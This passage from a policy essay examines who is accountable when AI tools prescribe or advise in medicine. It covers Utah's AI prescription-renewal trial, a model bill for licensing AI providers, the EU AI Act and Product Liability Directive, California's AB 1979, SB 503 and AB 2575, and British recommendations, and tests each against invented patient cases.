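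The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the trial already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that practising clinicians had vetted the plan and that the board had only an advisory role. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but officials said the members should have agreed on it at a public meeting.

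The reply was a good answer for phase one, but it did less to address the board's objection to the later phases, which are the point of the trial.

In January, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a doctor, called its software "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study is a poor test of how well the software judges whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years.

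In July the dispute went national. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, and ten other organisations, including a teachers' and health workers' union and a doctors' group, wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose own AI policy already holds doctors responsible for how they use these tools. They asked it to press state boards to oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed whether they were legal and safe. They also proposed five principles:

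- a clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances should answer for each prescription;
- boards should require records of when clinicians step in or reject the AI's output;
- patients should know when AI is involved and how far a physician reviews its work;
- companies should keep records good enough for an investigation;
- boards should work with federal regulators where the software may be a medical device.

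The first principle would rule out phase three, however good the results from the first two.

### Where the trial stood in late 2026

Utah did not suspend the trial. The medical board set up a working group that meets regularly with the office, and the office promised outside evaluation of new proposals. In October the state added three more trials (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). One covers renewals by another company, August AI. In the second, AI plans pelvic floor exercises, and in the third, it prescribes acne treatments.

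Doctronic's 12-month term ran out in late October, and its agreement allows one extension of up to a year. In late November the office's FAQ still gave October 2026 as the end date and did not mention an extension or any group of drugs reaching phase two. It is therefore unclear whether the agreement was extended, or whether Doctronic's software has ever sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a physician approving it first.

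### Who could be disciplined

Suppose the trial reaches phase three. Mr C, an invented patient, takes the blood thinner apixaban and has recently started taking ibuprofen for his back, which adds to his risk of bleeding. The software does not ask about ibuprofen, renews the apixaban, and he has a severe bleed. (The office's May memorandum called for a question about such painkillers before each renewal.)

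The physician named on the prescription never saw Mr C's request, and the waiver protects her. It does not protect the pharmacist, because it covers only clinicians who work for Doctronic. The pharmacist was the last licensed person to handle the prescription, so she could easily become the moral crumple zone, even though she may not have known that Mr C was taking ibuprofen, which is sold without a prescription.

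A board would learn more from the physicians who approved the software's list of questions, though it would first have to find out who they were. Their decision affected every patient on apixaban. The waiver probably would not cover them, since they did more than put their names on prescriptions.

The software has no licence that could be suspended, but the office can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic has no property right in taking part in the trial. Ending the agreement is a quicker way to protect patients than removing a doctor's licence, which in some states requires clear and convincing proof. It would also stop all of the software's renewals at once, including the safe ones.

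Ending an agreement does less to establish what went wrong. The state need not prove misconduct or give a reason, and an agreement can also expire after a year. Doctronic could still sell its other services in Utah and seek approval elsewhere (it was in talks with Texas, Arizona and Missouri in January). Unlike a medical board, the office that would decide whether to end the agreement also has a duty to foster innovation.

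A tribunal can ask a doctor whether she has understood her mistake, as one did with Bawa-Garba. Engineers can correct a software fault for every patient and test the correction, which may be more reliable than a doctor's promise to take more care. But someone has to make the company show that it has corrected the fault and tested the result.

### Whether to license the AI

One way to hold the company accountable is to give it a licence that the state can take away. In September 2026, the Cicero Institute published the latest version of a model bill that would do this. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. Azra Bihorac, a doctor who writes about AI in medicine, describes and criticises the bill's terms in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*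 (2026).

The bill would let a company use AI to provide care, including diagnosing and prescribing without a human supervising each case. The company would first receive a two-year provisional licence, then a full licence if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state did not decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would receive it automatically, based on its own sworn statement. The physician the company named as medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's output.

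The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea that AI can be licensed as a physician, a position summarised in the title of an article about its policy, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Yet its October 2026 framework would let an AI system perform a defined clinical task if there were good evidence that it could do so. The framework uses the term "licensure" for this, but a footnote specifies that it does not mean a licence to practise medicine.

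The two sides disagree more about what the state should approve than about whether AI may ever act alone. The AMA would have the state approve one task at a time, much as Utah has done with renewals. The Cicero bill would have the state approve a company as a health provider.

Cicero's approach would help Mr C because the bill recognises a provider–patient relationship between him and the company, so he would not have to argue that a physician who never saw his request had treated him. The bill also creates a licence that the state could revoke. Licensing also has support outside the industry. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI, according to TechTarget.

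Access to care is the strongest reason to let AI do some of this work. By one estimate in the office's memorandum, 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. When the state announced its new trials in October, an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said that up to 40 per cent of today's providers were expected to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). For some patients, the alternative to an AI renewal is running out of medication. Even patients who have a doctor may get their renewal from a colleague of that doctor who is working through a queue and barely looks at their records.

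The memorandum also links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. But people stop taking drugs for many reasons, including side effects and cost, so quicker renewals would help only some of them.

Bihorac makes the best case against licensing AI as a provider. A board can examine a doctor, discipline her and ask her to explain a choice. Under the bill, software would make the decision, the one named physician would be shielded, and the board could only fine the company or revoke its licence. The bill would also let a company move from renewing statins to diagnosing chest pain under the same licence. Any rule that materially restricted its scope would need a two-thirds vote of a board appointed by the governor.

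Both sides have money at stake. The bill warns against protecting the economic interests of established professions, and the AMA represents doctors whose work AI could take over. Bihorac replies that the bill plainly benefits AI companies, for example by capping some damages for those taking part in a state trial.

After Mr C's bleed, a state that followed the AMA's approach could withdraw approval for blood thinners but let the software keep renewing statins, which would preserve much of the benefit for patients without a doctor. The state would still need someone to investigate the bleed and publish the findings, and neither Utah's agreement nor the drug list assigns anyone to do so.

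## Laws and proposals that place duties on hospitals and developers

Utah's medical board could only advise the state, and the Federation of State Medical Boards can only recommend that hospitals train doctors to use AI and tell them how well it performs. Legislators can make such measures compulsory. The European Union and California have passed laws that bind the developers of medical AI and the organisations that use it, known as deployers, which are usually hospitals. British officials have promised reforms but have not yet changed the law.

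Laws of this kind can help a clinician avoid a mistake by giving her the information and authority to reject bad advice. They can also help her after a mistake by holding the hospital or developer responsible for its part, but few do both.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that use AI and need certification by an outside body, such as most programs that read scans, and software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Article 14 binds the developer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

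- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The developer of a program that reads head scans would therefore have to explain which patients the program handles badly and let the radiologist reject its findings. Awareness of automation bias may help little by itself, since the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial still followed bad advice.

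Article 26 requires a hospital that deploys an AI system to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears dangerous. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, conclude that hospitals in practice need staff who understand AI well enough to overrule it.

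For clinicians, "authority" is probably the most useful word in the article. If a hospital puts a doctor in charge of overseeing a tool and then disciplines her for rejecting its advice, it has arguably given her no authority. But the Act does not require the overseer to be the doctor who treats the patient. A hospital could give the job to a specialist who checks the tool's results once a month, which would do little for a doctor on the night shift. The Act also does not specify how much time an overseer needs, although a court might treat time as part of the support that the article requires.

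Hospitals must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, but proceedings against a clinician may begin much later. The medical board contacted Ako Jacintho, the San Francisco doctor, about five years after his patient died. By then, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the record of what its software had shown him.

Developers and deployers that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so some public hospitals may face small fines or none.

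These duties have not started yet. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues told hospitals to prepare for August and cited an EU-commissioned study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU then postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

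### Suing a developer in the EU

Fines don't compensate injured patients, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) should make it easier for them to get compensation from developers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A scan reader that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

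The 1985 rules left it unclear whether software on its own was a product. Lawton and colleagues found the same gap in Britain's Consumer Protection Act. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its developer is liable as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Because the directive applies to software of any kind, it would cover a simple prescribing rule like the one that may have misled Dr A, whereas the AI Act probably would not.

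The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the instructions, how people could foreseeably use the product, and whether it keeps learning after the sale.

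A wrong answer is therefore not always a defect. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of brain bleeds, as its instructions state, and radiologists working alone miss 8 per cent. If the program misses a patient's bleed, a court may well find that she could not expect perfection. She has a much better case if she has had a previous stroke and the instructions don't mention that the program misses 20 per cent of bleeds in such patients.

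She would struggle to discover this by herself, so the directive gives her some help with proof:

- Once she has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
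- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But it is responsible for its own updates, and for failing to supply an update the product needed to stay safe.

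The directive also limits how much a developer can gain by blaming the doctor. If a court awards a patient €500,000 and finds the developer and a careless doctor equally at fault, the developer still owes the patient the full amount. The developer can then ask the doctor's employer for a contribution, perhaps €250,000, if national law allows.

This weakens one of the incentives behind the liability sink, because suing the developer becomes cheaper and more likely to succeed. The patient can still sue the doctor for negligence, and will probably do so when the doctor's mistake is easy to prove, such as leaving a test result unopened. The directive does not cover a hospital that merely uses a product, unless the hospital has substantially modified it. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people bring negligence claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

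### How California's AB 1979 became weaker

California Assembly member Mia Bonta introduced AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, a union. The bill originally targeted AI that replaced professional judgement, but that wording met heavy opposition, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April text. Legislators had changed the bill again by July, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of that version.

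| | Text of 23 April 2026 | Text of 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect professional judgement | Ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when reviewing and approving a decision based on the system's output | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |
| Clinical decisions based solely on the output | Banned | No ban |
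| AI that directs unlicensed staff in licensed work | Banned | Banned |
| AI that performs licensed clinical work independently | No separate ban | Banned |
| Enforcement | Professional regulators, injunctions, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | Professional regulators and injunctions |

Under the April text, a hospital would have broken the law whenever a doctor approved the software's recommendation without thinking about it. Under the July text, it can comply even if she never thinks about it, provided it took reasonable steps to leave her free to do so. Cigna's medical directors could have opened the patients' files too. (They work for an insurer, so this law would not cover them.)

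The change is defensible because a hospital cannot observe a doctor's thinking, and the April text would have made it responsible for every lapse of attention by its staff. But legislators could have kept a duty within the hospital's control, such as allowing enough time for review. The law does not mention time, staffing or information about the tool. A nurse with forty alerts to clear in an hour could argue that she has no real ability to exercise judgement, and a court or regulator would have to decide whether the hospital's steps were reasonable.

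Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), keeps the duty from the July version. But Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) says the law requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgement, which is closer to the April wording.

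Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies had objected that the bill defined AI too broadly, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). In the final law, the duty to protect judgement applies only to AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, but the bans apply to any tool that includes AI. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, so Dr A's software might fall outside both the duty and the bans if it followed a fixed rule. The state's hospital and medical associations ended up neutral, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, relaying a Mercury News report.

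The new ban on independent clinical work is clearer than the duty to protect judgement. The ban would probably stop a California clinic from copying phase three of Utah's prescription trial. It covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, but not companies that deal directly with patients. However, California already allows only licensed humans to practise medicine.

It is unclear whether the law forbids anything that hospitals do now. Spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' union gave the Mercury News no examples. A complaint that the National Union of Healthcare Workers made in July against Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, may describe one. The union alleged that an algorithm recommended levels of mental health care without supervision by a licensed clinician. Kaiser's spokeswoman did not answer the newspaper's questions about the complaint, but said in general that clinicians,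 not technology, make its care decisions.

The law's enforcement provisions also fit its main duty poorly. That duty falls on organisations, but the law expressly gives the medical boards jurisdiction over violations by physicians. A licensing board can seek an injunction against a hospital only if the violation amounts to practising without a licence, and failing to protect a nurse's judgement would not. Regulators keep their other existing powers, so a hospital might still face consequences, but the penalty of $2,500 per violation has been removed.

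In arguing for AB 1979, Bonta cited a 2023 study in which a biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73 to 62 per cent. She said it showed that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The bill protects clinicians' ability to disagree with a model, but the clinicians in the study presumably had that ability.

A second California law, SB 503, may do more to help clinicians recognise a bad recommendation. From January 2027, developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance, including how well the data represent different groups. Deployers must monitor for biased effects and try to reduce them. This would address Lawton and colleagues' example of a diabetes tool that works less well for some ethnic groups, if the hospital passes the information on to the doctor.

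### AB 2575, the bill that Newsom vetoed

AB 2575, by Assembly member Liz Ortega, would have made hospitals pass it on. In the April version, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of that bill describes, anyone who used a clinical decision support system or saw its outputs would have received a written notice. It had to cover:

- the developer, the intended patients and users, and the tool's role in decisions;
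- known risks, limits and uses to avoid;
- the inputs, and how the system turns them into outputs;
- the training data or research behind it, including known biases and how relevant the data were to the place where staff used it;
- how the developer and hospital had validated it and would maintain it;
- the clinician's right to override it when the standard of care or the law required.

New staff would have received the notice when they started, and existing staff at least 90 days before a new tool or a material change. Hospitals would also have had to circulate an updated inventory of their tools every year, starting by 1 February 2028.

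In Dr A's case, a list of inputs might have shown that the software could use a three-week-old blood test. But a hospital with 50 tools would have had to send her 50 notices, and late at night she would hardly have remembered one line about kidney results. A coalition of health and business groups said the bill would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements". A date beside the blood result on the screen would have helped her more. Full notices would still have helped an investigator, or a colleague with time to look for problems.

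LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the bill still included the notice duty in June. The version that legislators passed on 31 August, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), omitted that duty but kept two protections.

One proposal would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker who gave direct patient care "based solely" on her decision to override a tool or rely on it. She would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow the hospital's written policies, except any policy that required her to accept a tool's output or forbade her to override it. If her employer retaliated, she could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law.

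The other protection concerned lawsuits. California already bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause, a later event so important that it ends the company's responsibility. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool from making that argument. These defendants could still have asked a jury to assign part of the fault to the clinician, or shown that they had warned the hospital about the tool's limits.

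Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He supported the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it rarely does.

His first reason is a good one. A hospital that dismisses a nurse for rejecting an alert and for arriving late three times has not dismissed her only for rejecting the alert, and a careful employer could almost always find a second reason. The bill tried to address his other concern by freeing the commissioner from deciding whether the worker had met the standard of care. But if the hospital claimed it had dismissed her for a dangerous override, the commissioner would still have needed some idea of whether it was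 dangerous.

The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objects that the bill would have stopped hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the bill's effect. Hospitals could not have punished a nurse for a reasonable override that turned out badly, but they could still have disciplined one whose override fell below the standard of care.

Another new law, SB 947, gives Californian clinicians some protection. From July 2027, an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone based on software output alone. If a program flags a nurse because she rejects more alerts than her colleagues, a manager will need other evidence, such as a review of her cases. That is better than the treatment some of the nurses in Bridgend received, but the law doesn't stop a manager from citing the override itself as the reason for discipline or dismissal.

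### British recommendations and the search for someone to sue

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advised the British government, published 44 recommendations in September 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, accepted all of them in October. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) explains that accepting them does not immediately change the law. The MHRA plans to publish a detailed timetable by spring 2027.

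Several of the Commission's recommendations affect clinicians. It wants regulators to keep checking AI after it reaches hospitals, instead of concentrating on approval beforehand. It wants stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to the official announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. It also wants contracts to divide responsibilities between suppliers and health providers. The MHRA will set up a working group to clarify who is responsible for what, with members from the health department, the hospital inspectorate, professional regulators and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England.

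Lawton and colleagues point out that a supplier's contract may prevent the hospital or doctor from recovering any of the damages. Better contracts could fix this, but a contract between a hospital and a supplier doesn't bind the General Medical Council, which could still investigate a doctor even if the supplier had agreed to pay for every injury. It would help her more if the professional regulators in the working group agreed to ask what the hospital had told her about the tool.

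The Medical Protection Society, the doctors' defence organisation, wants the law changed. *Avoiding the AI 'off-switch'* (2025), its white paper with researchers in York and Bradford, calls for product liability to be reformed before AI tools make recommendations to clinicians. Until then, it says, the tools should give information and leave the recommendation to the clinician. The Society has an obvious interest in moving claims away from its members. But the EU has already made much of this change, so from December a patient in Dublin may find it considerably easier to sue a software developer than a patient in Belfast or London.

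The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges under one of England's most senior judges, is preparing a statement of how existing English law deals with harm caused by AI. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reported in 2026 that the final statement was due shortly, and that the Taskforce had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality. A patient therefore cannot sue the software and has to find a person or organisation at fault. The statement will not bind the courts, although an English judge adopted the Taskforce's earlier analysis of cryptocurrency. The new statement could make claims more predictable, but it cannot close a gap in the 1987 Act.

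### Objections to the new duties

Developers argue that such duties make useful tools more expensive or keep them off the market. Suppose a program reads 100,000 scans a year, and the new directive leads to two extra successful claims a year against its developer, at €500,000 each. That adds €10 to the cost of each scan. The hospital's insurer or the patient was already bearing some of this cost, but spending on lawyers, records and insurance is extra, and a small company will find it harder to afford than a large one. Complying with the AI Act is likewise harder for small hospitals and clinics, since a rural clinic may have nobody who can evaluate an algorithm.

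The California Hospital Association told senators in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that health providers use AI only to assist with care decisions, not to make them. If so, hospitals should find it easy to promise that staff may disagree with the software.

Another objection is that clinicians will check less carefully if someone else pays the damages for their mistakes. AB 2575 was open to this objection because it protected workers who relied on a tool as well as those who overrode it. But employers and insurers already pay most of the damages, and clinicians have other reasons to be careful, such as keeping their licences and protecting their patients. None of these laws removes the clinician's own duty of care.

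Full personal responsibility has not made checking reliable either. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that clinicians make "false confirmation" errors in 5 to 30 per cent of decisions, because they wrongly feel reassured when AI agrees with their first impression. A right to override the AI cannot help in these cases, because the clinician sees no reason to use it.

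The duties are also hard to enforce from outside. A hospital can show an inspector its training certificates and a policy that welcomes disagreement, even if staff know that managers dislike them overriding the software. As with Cigna's denials, an inspector would learn more by asking how often staff reject the software's advice and what happened to the last ten who did. Hospitals could respond by encouraging a few unnecessary overrides to raise the rate.

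### A hospital that makes its doctors follow a tool

Omeljančiuk and colleagues want a ban on "forced automation" and a guarantee that clinicians keep their authority. A hypothetical hospital illustrates how far the laws would go towards such a ban. It requires emergency doctors to use an AI tool that estimates heart attack risk in patients with chest pain. If the tool rates a patient as low-risk, the doctor must send her home unless a consultant agrees to admit her.

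Dr D sees a 52-year-old woman who is pale and sweating. The tool rates her as low-risk because its developer trained it mostly on men. The developer did not mention this in the instructions. Dr D wants to admit her, but the consultant is in the operating theatre and does not answer. Dr D sends her home, where she dies of a heart attack.

| Instrument | Developer | Hospital | Would it have helped Dr D admit her? |
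|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (from August 2028 for medical devices) | Must explain the tool's limits and allow overrides | Must give overseers authority | Yes, if the hospital had made him an overseer |
| Product Liability Directive | Owes her family full compensation if a defect caused her death | Not liable unless it substantially modified the tool | No |
| AB 1979 | No duty to protect judgement | Must take reasonable steps to preserve his ability to use his judgement | Probably |
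| SB 503 | Must disclose how well the training data represent women | Must look for bias and try to reduce it | Only if the hospital had told him or corrected the tool |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Could not use his failure to override to end its own liability | The same, and could not punish him solely for an override | Yes, by protecting his job |
| British recommendations | Stronger monitoring, and contracts that set out its responsibilities | The same contracts, and clearer responsibilities | Not directly |

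The hospital would say that junior doctors often need a consultant's approval, and that this is good supervision. This defence is reasonable if Dr D needs approval for every admission. But if he needs it only when he disagrees with the tool, the hospital has given the tool more authority than the doctor, which is hard to reconcile with either AB 1979 or Article 26.

A milder policy would require Dr D to consult the tool but let him decide. This can be good practice when strong evidence supports the tool. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that refusing without justification to use an accurate tool would be a professional failure. Under this policy, the hospital would have a better defence and Dr D would have a weaker one, because he could have admitted the patient himself.

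In its 2019 policy, *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care*, the American Medical Association calls for whoever mandates the use of AI to bear all the applicable liability if the mandate prevents people from reducing the risk of harm. It also wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. This is only the position of a doctors' organisation, but it puts the cost on the people who can change the rule. A hospital that expected to pay would have good reason to make sure that a consultant was always available by telephone.

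Clearing Dr D of all liability would go too far if he had barely looked at his patient and never called anyone. His defence depends on showing that he saw the danger and that the hospital's rule stopped him from acting on it. In Europe or California, he would need a note of the unanswered call, written before the patient left.
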